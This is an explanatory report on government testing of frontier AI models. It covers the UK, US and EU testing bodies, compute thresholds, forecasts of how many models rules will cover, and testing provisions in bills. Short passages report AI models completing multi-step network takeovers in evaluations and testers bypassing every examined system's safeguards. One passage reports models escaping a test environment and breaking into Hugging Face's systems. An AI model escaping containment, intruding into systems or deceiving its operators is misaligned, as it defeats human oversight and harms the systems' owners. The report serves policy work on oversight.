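# Government capacity to test frontier AI models, and how it must grow with the number of models covered

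## Why governments test frontier AI models, and which bodies do it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and a handful of mostly American companies build them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies to look for dangerous abilities in these models, often before the public can use them. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the US has a testing centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI), and the European Commission has its AI Office. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express.

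A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Capability would be the natural criterion, but nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested, so lawmakers often set a threshold for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, stays the same however large training runs become. A relative threshold moves with the frontier and might be one tenth of the largest training run to date. Governments can also select models by ability. In the US, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of hacking skill to define a "covered frontier model", according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), by Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the American testing centre. A covered model is any model that a threshold or an official designation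 brings under a rule.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published when the institute was founded, lists four areas for evaluators to start with: abilities that would help someone do harm, for instance in hacking or biology; effects on society; the strength of safeguards; and anything that might let a system escape human control, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

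Evaluations vary greatly in size. A screening test is short, mostly automated, and used to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation. A full evaluation covers several risk areas and includes elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which the model performs best. Elicitation takes skilled people, and a tester who does too little of it can easily mistake a capable model for a weak one. Testing by someone other than the developer is usually called third-party evaluation.

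### One government test

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* illustrates the work well. Anthropic, a US developer, had announced the model on 7 April 2026. AISI gave it capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI had also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

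AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, so a tester with a larger budget would probably have found the model more dangerous.

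These results were soon out of date. Mythos Preview had failed a second simulation, which centred on industrial control systems. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network simulation in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. For anyone planning a testing body, this pace of change may matter more than the 73%, because a single evaluation per model is unlikely to be enough if versions a month apart score so differently.

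### Why a public body, when developers test too

Developers run tests of this kind themselves, and the most common reason for governments to do so too is conflict of interest. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in releasing it, and it also decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, said in The Indian Express that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Developers told a House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

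OpenAI has argued that independent verification would be better than letting laboratories largely decide their own safety rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. This is weaker support than it looks because, as TechRadar points out, a very rich company can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than its smaller rivals.

Governments also test models because some evaluations draw on classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and states classify much of that knowledge. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. This may be an overstatement, since developers can hire people with the right background, but those people cannot bring classified material with them. The agreements that the US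 centre, then called CAISI, signed with developers in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Government testing also makes results comparable, which is a less familiar argument for it but perhaps the most practical one. Each developer picks its own tests, so readers cannot safely compare one company's figures with another's. A public body can put everyone's models through the same exercise, as AISI did when it ran models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on its corporate network. After two years of testing, AISI had found some way round the safeguards of every system it examined, but the strength of protection varied across companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Between two generations of models, the time its testers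 needed to find a general method of bypassing the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours. A developer would struggle to compare companies this way because its rivals do not give it their unreleased models.

The opposing case is that developers know their models best. They built them, can inspect the training and internal workings, and have far more staff and computing power than any government tester. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies while government tries to catch up, though it treats this as a reason to build public capacity. Developers also see a model first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the private testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart, badly aligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before most outsiders see it (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't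 keep up*, 2026). His point can also support bringing in outside testers earlier.

Two proposals would leave more of the work with industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a standards body funded by frontier developers and modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would test models that companies volunteer, up to thirty days before release. An October 2026 accord between the White House and technology companies relies on voluntary standards, and the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

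Outside testers do have fewer resources than developers, but that does not fully justify leaving testing to the companies, because part of the outsiders' disadvantage comes from the developers' own choices. Axios found that testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage, and that some now get days where they used to get weeks. Having more resources also does not reduce a company's stake in the results. Taylor raises this objection to the Hassabis plan, which would place measurement inside the institutions being measured. The British government left developers responsible for safety testing and offered outside evaluation as a check. A body that only checks developers' testing can be much smaller than a developer's safety team, provided it can still design and run its own tests.

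### AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office

AISI is the oldest of the three. The British government launched it on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first AI Safety Summit, and built it out of a four-month-old taskforce, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2026 the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office.

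AISI has no statutory power, and developers deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in September 2026 in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no responsibility for decisions about release. Voluntary cooperation still allowed it to test over 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

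A year later, goodwill was not always enough to secure access. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other new models until American authorities had tested them, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the minister warned, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

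The American body has changed its name twice. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and established it in February 2024 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, where it remains. An early staff member recalled on Lawfare that its mandate was to write guidelines, do research and test models before release. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more attention to the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In the second half of 2026 it took its present name, which matches the term "super intelligence" that President Trump often uses for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations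 of risks to national security, above all in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

CAISSI's mandate also covers foreign models. Under its earlier name, CAISI, it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing permission, because anyone can download that model. Like AISI, it cannot compel access, so it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model. The Decoder reported that by May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on versions with weaker safeguards that the developers supplied for the purpose. Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills to give the centre a basis in statute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. A June 2026 text of H.R. 9363, published by the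 House Science Committee (2026), includes evaluations of systems from the US and from foreign adversaries. A law requiring the centre to test models would not by itself oblige companies to provide them.

Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the AI Office has the legal power to compel providers of AI models to cooperate. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the EU AI Act entered into force, and it alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models under that Act. It can request evaluations of a model, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Besides testing, it publishes guidelines, works with standards bodies, leads the drafting of a code of practice for developers and represents the Commission abroad. The right to request an evaluation is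 of little use unless somebody can run the evaluation, or at least check the result. The Commons committee wants comparable powers in Britain, but it would give them to a new regulator and leave AISI to supply the technical evidence.

### Why capacity became a public question in 2026

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic found intrusions by its own models soon afterwards. By September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was asking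 ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Those events shifted the debate from whether governments should test models to whether they could keep up. Taylor wrote in August that the original American team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the frontier developers, and that the gap had not closed since. To close it, governments need a rough idea of how large a testing body should be, which depends on how many models a rule covers, how often the body tests each one and how much work each test takes.

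## Counting the models a threshold will catch

The EU and California both use training compute to identify the models that concern them most, but California's threshold is ten times higher. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes the compute used in later fine-tuning. Both thresholds are fixed, although the European Commission can change the EU one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on compute and other factors. In its guidance on AI agents, it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

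Some lawmakers have set thresholds in money. The California act reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. This probably has little effect on the number of models covered, because a few rich companies train most of those near the frontier. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost more than $100 million to train. The amount of compute that a cost threshold corresponds to rises as computing gets cheaper, but slowly. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, it takes almost nine years for a fixed sum to buy ten times as much compute. The largest training runs grow that much in under two years, so the number of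 models above a cost threshold would grow almost as fast as the number above a fixed compute threshold.

Executive Order 14409 uses a classified hacking benchmark rather than a compute or money threshold. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and developers take part voluntarily. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot count the models it covers. Reports also differ on its scope. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the top products of American developers (Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*), whereas a senior NSA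 official wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

A capability threshold requires testing a model to find out whether it is covered, so the agency always tests more models than it ends up covering. With a compute threshold, the developer can usually tell from its own records whether a model is covered, and outsiders can make a rough forecast.

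### From computing power to a number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is the earliest detailed forecast of how many models will exceed compute thresholds. It estimates how much computing power the world will use for training, divides it among models of different sizes, and counts the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning start with the total computing power used for AI. One forecast they use has it growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, partly because there are more and better chips and partly because AI developers take a larger share of them. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew faster, by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning weight the lower figure three times as heavily as the higher one, which gives annual growth by a factor of about 4.1 (0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3). They call this weighting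 subjective and add random variation around the result.

Only part of this computing power goes into training models the public will see. Kumar and Manning put that share at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, running research experiments and using models in-house.

The next step is to divide the year's training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, models whose size is at most a fraction m of the year's largest training run account for a share m^k of that compute, where k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90% of the compute, models in the next factor of ten down use 9%, and models in the factor of ten below that use 0.9%.

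This still leaves open how large the largest run is. Kumar and Manning assume that it takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. In their worked example, a largest run that takes 50% leaves room for about 5 average-sized models within a factor of ten of it, while one that takes 5% leaves room for 56. Their simulation draws models at random from each size band until the band's compute runs out, and they repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

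The forecast counts depend mostly on the rule for dividing compute among models of different sizes. When k is 1, a band of models one tenth the size gets one tenth of the compute, so every band holds about the same number of models. The number near the frontier then depends on how concentrated the industry is and hardly at all on total compute. A relative threshold therefore gives a steady count. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in each year from 2025 to 2028.

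If the threshold stays fixed, the range of training compute between it and the frontier widens each year. Frontier compute grows 4.1 times a year, which widens the range by about 0.6 of a factor of ten. At roughly 15 new models a year per factor of ten, each year should bring about nine more new covered models than the year before. The total number of covered models therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially.

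### Running totals and new models per year

Kumar and Manning's best-known forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). These totals count every model ever released above the line. They include GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and which nobody will submit for a first evaluation in 2028.

A testing body's workload depends mainly on the number of new models each year, because most of the work comes when a model is new. That number is the difference between one year-end total and the next. The forecast is for 45 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026, so 32 are new in 2026. The table shows the same calculation for the other years, starting from 23 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26 at the end of 2024.

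| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total at year end | Above 10^25 FLOP, new | Above 10^26 FLOP, total at year end | Above 10^26 FLOP, new | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 34 | 15 |

These are differences between medians, so they only approximate the median yearly count. The number of new models above 10^25 grows by 8 to 10 each year, which is close to the result of the rough calculation.

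On these figures, a body that fully evaluates every new model above the EU threshold needs to handle about twice as many in 2028 as in 2025. The running total almost quadruples over the same period, but it matters more for work that continues after release, such as retesting old models with new methods.

These forecasts are very uncertain. At the 95th percentile, 105 models cross the EU threshold in 2028 instead of 48. The median count for the relative threshold is steady, but its 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models. An agency that hired enough staff to test 15 models a year could easily have twice that many to test.

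When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on the two growth rates, the 2028 median for the EU line moved from 165 to between 150 and 195. Giving training a much larger share of computing power, as another public estimate does, raised the median to 221. That version looks doubtful, though, because it puts 46 models above the line at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI had found 24.

The most important assumption is about smaller models. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, record-breaking or historically important. It misses few models near the frontier but many smaller ones, and by 2028 a model of 10^25 FLOP will be far below the frontier. When Kumar and Manning allow for this by shifting compute towards smaller models (setting k between 0.5 and 0.7), the 2028 median rises to 359. They think their main medians are more likely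 to be too low than too high.

They also checked the method against the observed counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell inside their 90% intervals. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is probably weaker than that because they used data from those years to build the model.

### Why Epoch AI's projection is higher

A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published a projection that uses the same database but works in nearly the opposite direction. It first estimates the size of the largest training run from investment in the computing cluster, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then spreads the total number of notable models expected in a year over sizes below the largest run, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024 with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top.

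In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, the number of notable models grows 18% a year, and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP therefore rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. That means about 20 new models in 2026, 50 in 2027, and an average of nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029.

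Epoch AI also built two scenarios from what it considers plausible extremes. In the conservative one, investment levels off at $30 billion per cluster and 3 models a year come near the frontier. In the aggressive one, a single cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models come near the frontier in 2030. Across the two scenarios, 10 to 80 models exceed 10^26 at the start of 2027, and 61 to 528 do by 2030.

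Part of the gap between the two forecasts exists because Epoch AI's 235 is for a date one year later than Kumar and Manning's 81. When compared at the same date, the forecasts are close at first but then diverge. Epoch AI forecasts 30 models at the turn of 2027 and 80 a year later, while Kumar and Manning forecast 24 and 47.

One reason for the remaining difference is that Kumar and Manning work within a compute budget. They cut the share of computing power that goes to released models from 40% to 30% in 2027, so training compute grows only about 3.1 times that year, while Epoch AI's largest run keeps growing at its usual pace. The distribution of model sizes probably matters more. Kumar and Manning's rule puts about as many models in each size band as in the one above it, whereas the historical pattern that Epoch AI uses has a few models at the frontier and many more below it. Epoch AI expects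 fewer models near the frontier than Kumar and Manning do, only 11 in 2030, but its count of models above 10^26 rises quickly once the frontier has moved well past that threshold, because the threshold then falls in the size range where many models are concentrated.

The ranges are harder to compare than the medians. Kumar and Manning's intervals come from random variation in the inputs and carry a stated probability. Epoch AI's range of 61 to 528 comes from scenarios with no stated probability, so it is not a 90% interval, and its width does not show that Epoch AI is less certain.

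In a more demanding test, Epoch AI used a simplified version of its approach and only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would appear above each of four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019. An agency that expects 20 or 30 models a year can tolerate an error of 5 in a two-year forecast. Neither forecast has much support beyond two years, and a hiring plan for 2030 should allow for being wrong by a factor of two or more.

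### What has appeared so far

Epoch AI keeps a public list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It has 33 entries, two of which, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Five American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) account for 23 of the 33. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks took less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they reached it.

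This count matches Kumar and Manning's forecast almost exactly, but only for mid-2025, when the newest models on the list appeared. The midpoint between their totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. The match is a weak test of the forecast, since about 30 of these models already existed when they published it. The list also omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere describes as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At least three known models are therefore above 10^26 FLOP.

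No reliable public count seems to include the models released in 2026, so the forecasts of 77 models above 10^25 and 24 to 30 above 10^26 by the end of this year remain untested. The indirect evidence fits them reasonably well. In April, tens of models were due to cross the EU line within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the whole year is 32. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The forecast behind Kumar and Manning's lower growth rate assumed that the stock of chips would grow 2.25 times a year, so growth has at least not fallen short.

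The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Many of these models are probably well below 10^25 FLOP, because the duty also applies to smaller models. This rough count suggests that the AI Office currently faces tens of models above that threshold rather than hundreds.

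Outside estimates for individual models are also imprecise. Developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, and in those cases Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's *AI Models* explains that in its wider database, even the estimates labelled "confident" can be off by a factor of three, and the "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Nine of the 33 models on the list have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so modest errors could move about a quarter of the list across the EU threshold.

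A regulator can improve on this by asking providers. Under the AI Act, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Notifications give the AI Office early warning of its workload, which matters because hiring staff takes longer than training a model. Epoch AI's projection starts from a frontier training run of about 100 days.

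### Models the counts leave out

Both forecasts depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks both were probably built on a model at about the level of GPT-4o. Guidelines under the EU AI Act, which Epoch AI cites, treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

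Most updates to a model use far less than a third, and some of them matter a lot for safety. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested may well have counted as one model in a count of training runs, despite the gap between their results. Companies that build on somebody else's model can add more versions, and Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast excludes these, though regulation may cover them.

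Models that developers do not announce are also missing. Rahman, Owen and You, who compiled an early version of Epoch AI's data, wrote in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) that laboratories may keep large models secret, and said they did not know how many had escaped notice. Kumar and Manning deliberately forecast only released models. This makes little difference for a rule that applies at release, but a rule that covers models in internal use would need another forecast, and there is hardly any public data to base one on.

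Some models on the lists will fall outside a given country's rules, which lowers the count. The EU does not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and four of Epoch AI's 33 models come from Chinese companies. Three others generate video, and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to them. Leaving out all seven would cut the list by about a fifth.

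Leaving out models that fall outside a jurisdiction may save less work than their number suggests, at least for downloadable models such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested although no American rule required it. Unannounced versions and updates probably add more work than these exclusions save, so an agency would do better to treat the forecasts as a minimum.

### Raising the line or letting it move

Epoch AI concluded from its projection that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either keep expanding or change the threshold. Rahman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that thresholds may have to rise to stay focused on the most capable models. In the EU, experts and several governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but by April it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi reported. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July left the obligations for general-purpose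 models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Raising a fixed threshold reduces the number of models it catches only temporarily. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, 17 new models would cross it in 2026 instead of 32, on Kumar and Manning's medians. By 2028 the figure would be 34, so the increase would delay the growth by about two years. Moving to 10^27 would cut the 2028 figure to 17, but the number would then start growing again. The Commission would have to raise the threshold regularly and, each time, persuade everyone that the models it was exempting from the rules were safe enough.

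A relative threshold does this automatically. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator look up the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. Any model trained during that period would be covered if it was at least a tenth the size of that model. Developers would know the threshold in advance, but not far in advance. A 100-day training run could still begin under one threshold and finish under another unless the rule specified which date counts. This matters less when the threshold rises, because the developer then faces fewer duties than it had planned for.

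The regulator also has to know the size of the largest training run, which outsiders currently do not. A threshold of one tenth of the largest known run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a compute estimate, only four are above that threshold and two are at it. But the largest known run dates from 2025, and frontier training compute has been growing about 5 times a year. If some developer has since kept to that trend without disclosing it, the correct threshold is at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's fixed threshold. A relative threshold therefore requires a rule that developers, including the very largest, report their training compute.

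One unusually large training run can also raise a relative threshold too far. In 2017, DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would therefore have been above every earlier model. Restricting the rule to general-purpose models would have avoided that case, but an unusually large language model could have the same effect. A threshold based on rank is less sensitive to outliers. Epoch AI, for example, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it was released.

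Raising the threshold also assumes that smaller models become less of a concern as larger ones appear. Kumar and Manning leave this open. They think the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. The relative view has some merit, because the most capable models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, and defenders have had time to prepare for what older models can do.

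But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one exists, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Epoch AI reports estimates of a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction each year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 in 2028 on the slow estimate, which is between the current EU threshold and California's higher one, and about 7 × 10^23 on the fast estimate, which is far below both. Over the same three years, a threshold set relative to frontier training compute would have risen about 125-fold if that compute kept growing 5 times a year.

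Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the problem worse. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. Neither a higher fixed threshold nor a relative one would catch such a model. The current EU threshold of 10^25 might not either, so there is reason to doubt that keeping it unchanged would solve the problem.

How soon this matters depends on how far cheaper models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 7 months. In that time the frontier's training compute grows by a factor of about 2.4. A model trained with as much compute as the frontier model used half a year earlier would be well within a factor of ten of the frontier, so a relative threshold would catch it. The threshold would miss a model that reached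 the same ability with much less compute, which algorithmic progress and distillation make possible.

A relative threshold is therefore a good way to choose models for full evaluation, but the case for it is weaker if nothing else covers the models below it. The EU can already cover some of those models, because the Commission has the power to designate models on other grounds. For the US, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public screen for compute or capability that would change over time, backed by the classified benchmark. The paper compares this with export controls, under which the government has long published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

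Either approach requires somebody to look at the smaller models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, more than half of which did not qualify as notable. A public agency could not fully evaluate all of these, but it would not need to. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it searched public leaderboards for models that scored as well as the weakest one known to be above that threshold. An agency could use the same method to find small models with surprisingly high scores and give them a screening test.

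## Turning covered models into a number of tests

A law can cover a model without requiring the government to test it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes duties to keep a way of shutting the system down and to report incidents, neither of which involves a government test. Under other proposals, officials would test a model before the developer uses it internally, before release and when a new version comes out. One model could easily need half a dozen tests in a year. A forecast of model numbers is therefore of little use for estimating workload without a close reading of what the law requires.

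### What the laws and bills require

The EU AI Act leaves routine testing to the provider. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to document the results. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation if the information it has gathered from a provider is insufficient to determine whether the provider complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has issued a formal alert about the model. Before either kind of evaluation, the Office must consult a board of member-state representatives. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access to the model, including its source code.

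Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to, so the Office could lawfully evaluate none in a given year and can match the number of evaluations to its staff. It still needs technical staff to judge whether each provider's information is sufficient, even when no test follows. A more serious weakness is that the Office will probably wait for a reason to evaluate, so a risk is likely to stay hidden if neither the provider's documents nor the scientific panel points to it.

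Under Executive Order 14409, the government uses the classified benchmark to identify covered models, then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to each model before it first goes to "trusted partners", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Each covered model therefore gets a benchmark run and one period of closer testing. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, so the number of tests depends on how many developers cooperate.

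Developers have had reasons besides goodwill to cooperate. In the same month as the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

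Three bills in Congress would go further. None is law, and they differ in who does the testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed by the government. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do the testing.

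The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but as of late November had published only a summary of the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

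The bill grew out of a June draft that required third-party audits of the largest developers twice a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so the draft would have meant about ten audits a year, however many models they released. But an auditor who comes every six months may first see a model months after its public release.

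Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private auditors would run the tests, but the government would still have to decide on every covered release. Reading an auditor's report takes less work than running an evaluation, but an official who has never run one would have difficulty judging whether the auditor tested the model thoroughly enough.

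The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would create the most government testing. Its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft in December. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft would also let the government require a company to limit how fast its models gain abilities. To enforce such a limit, evaluators would have to measure those abilities repeatedly during development, so counting only released models would understate the number of tests.

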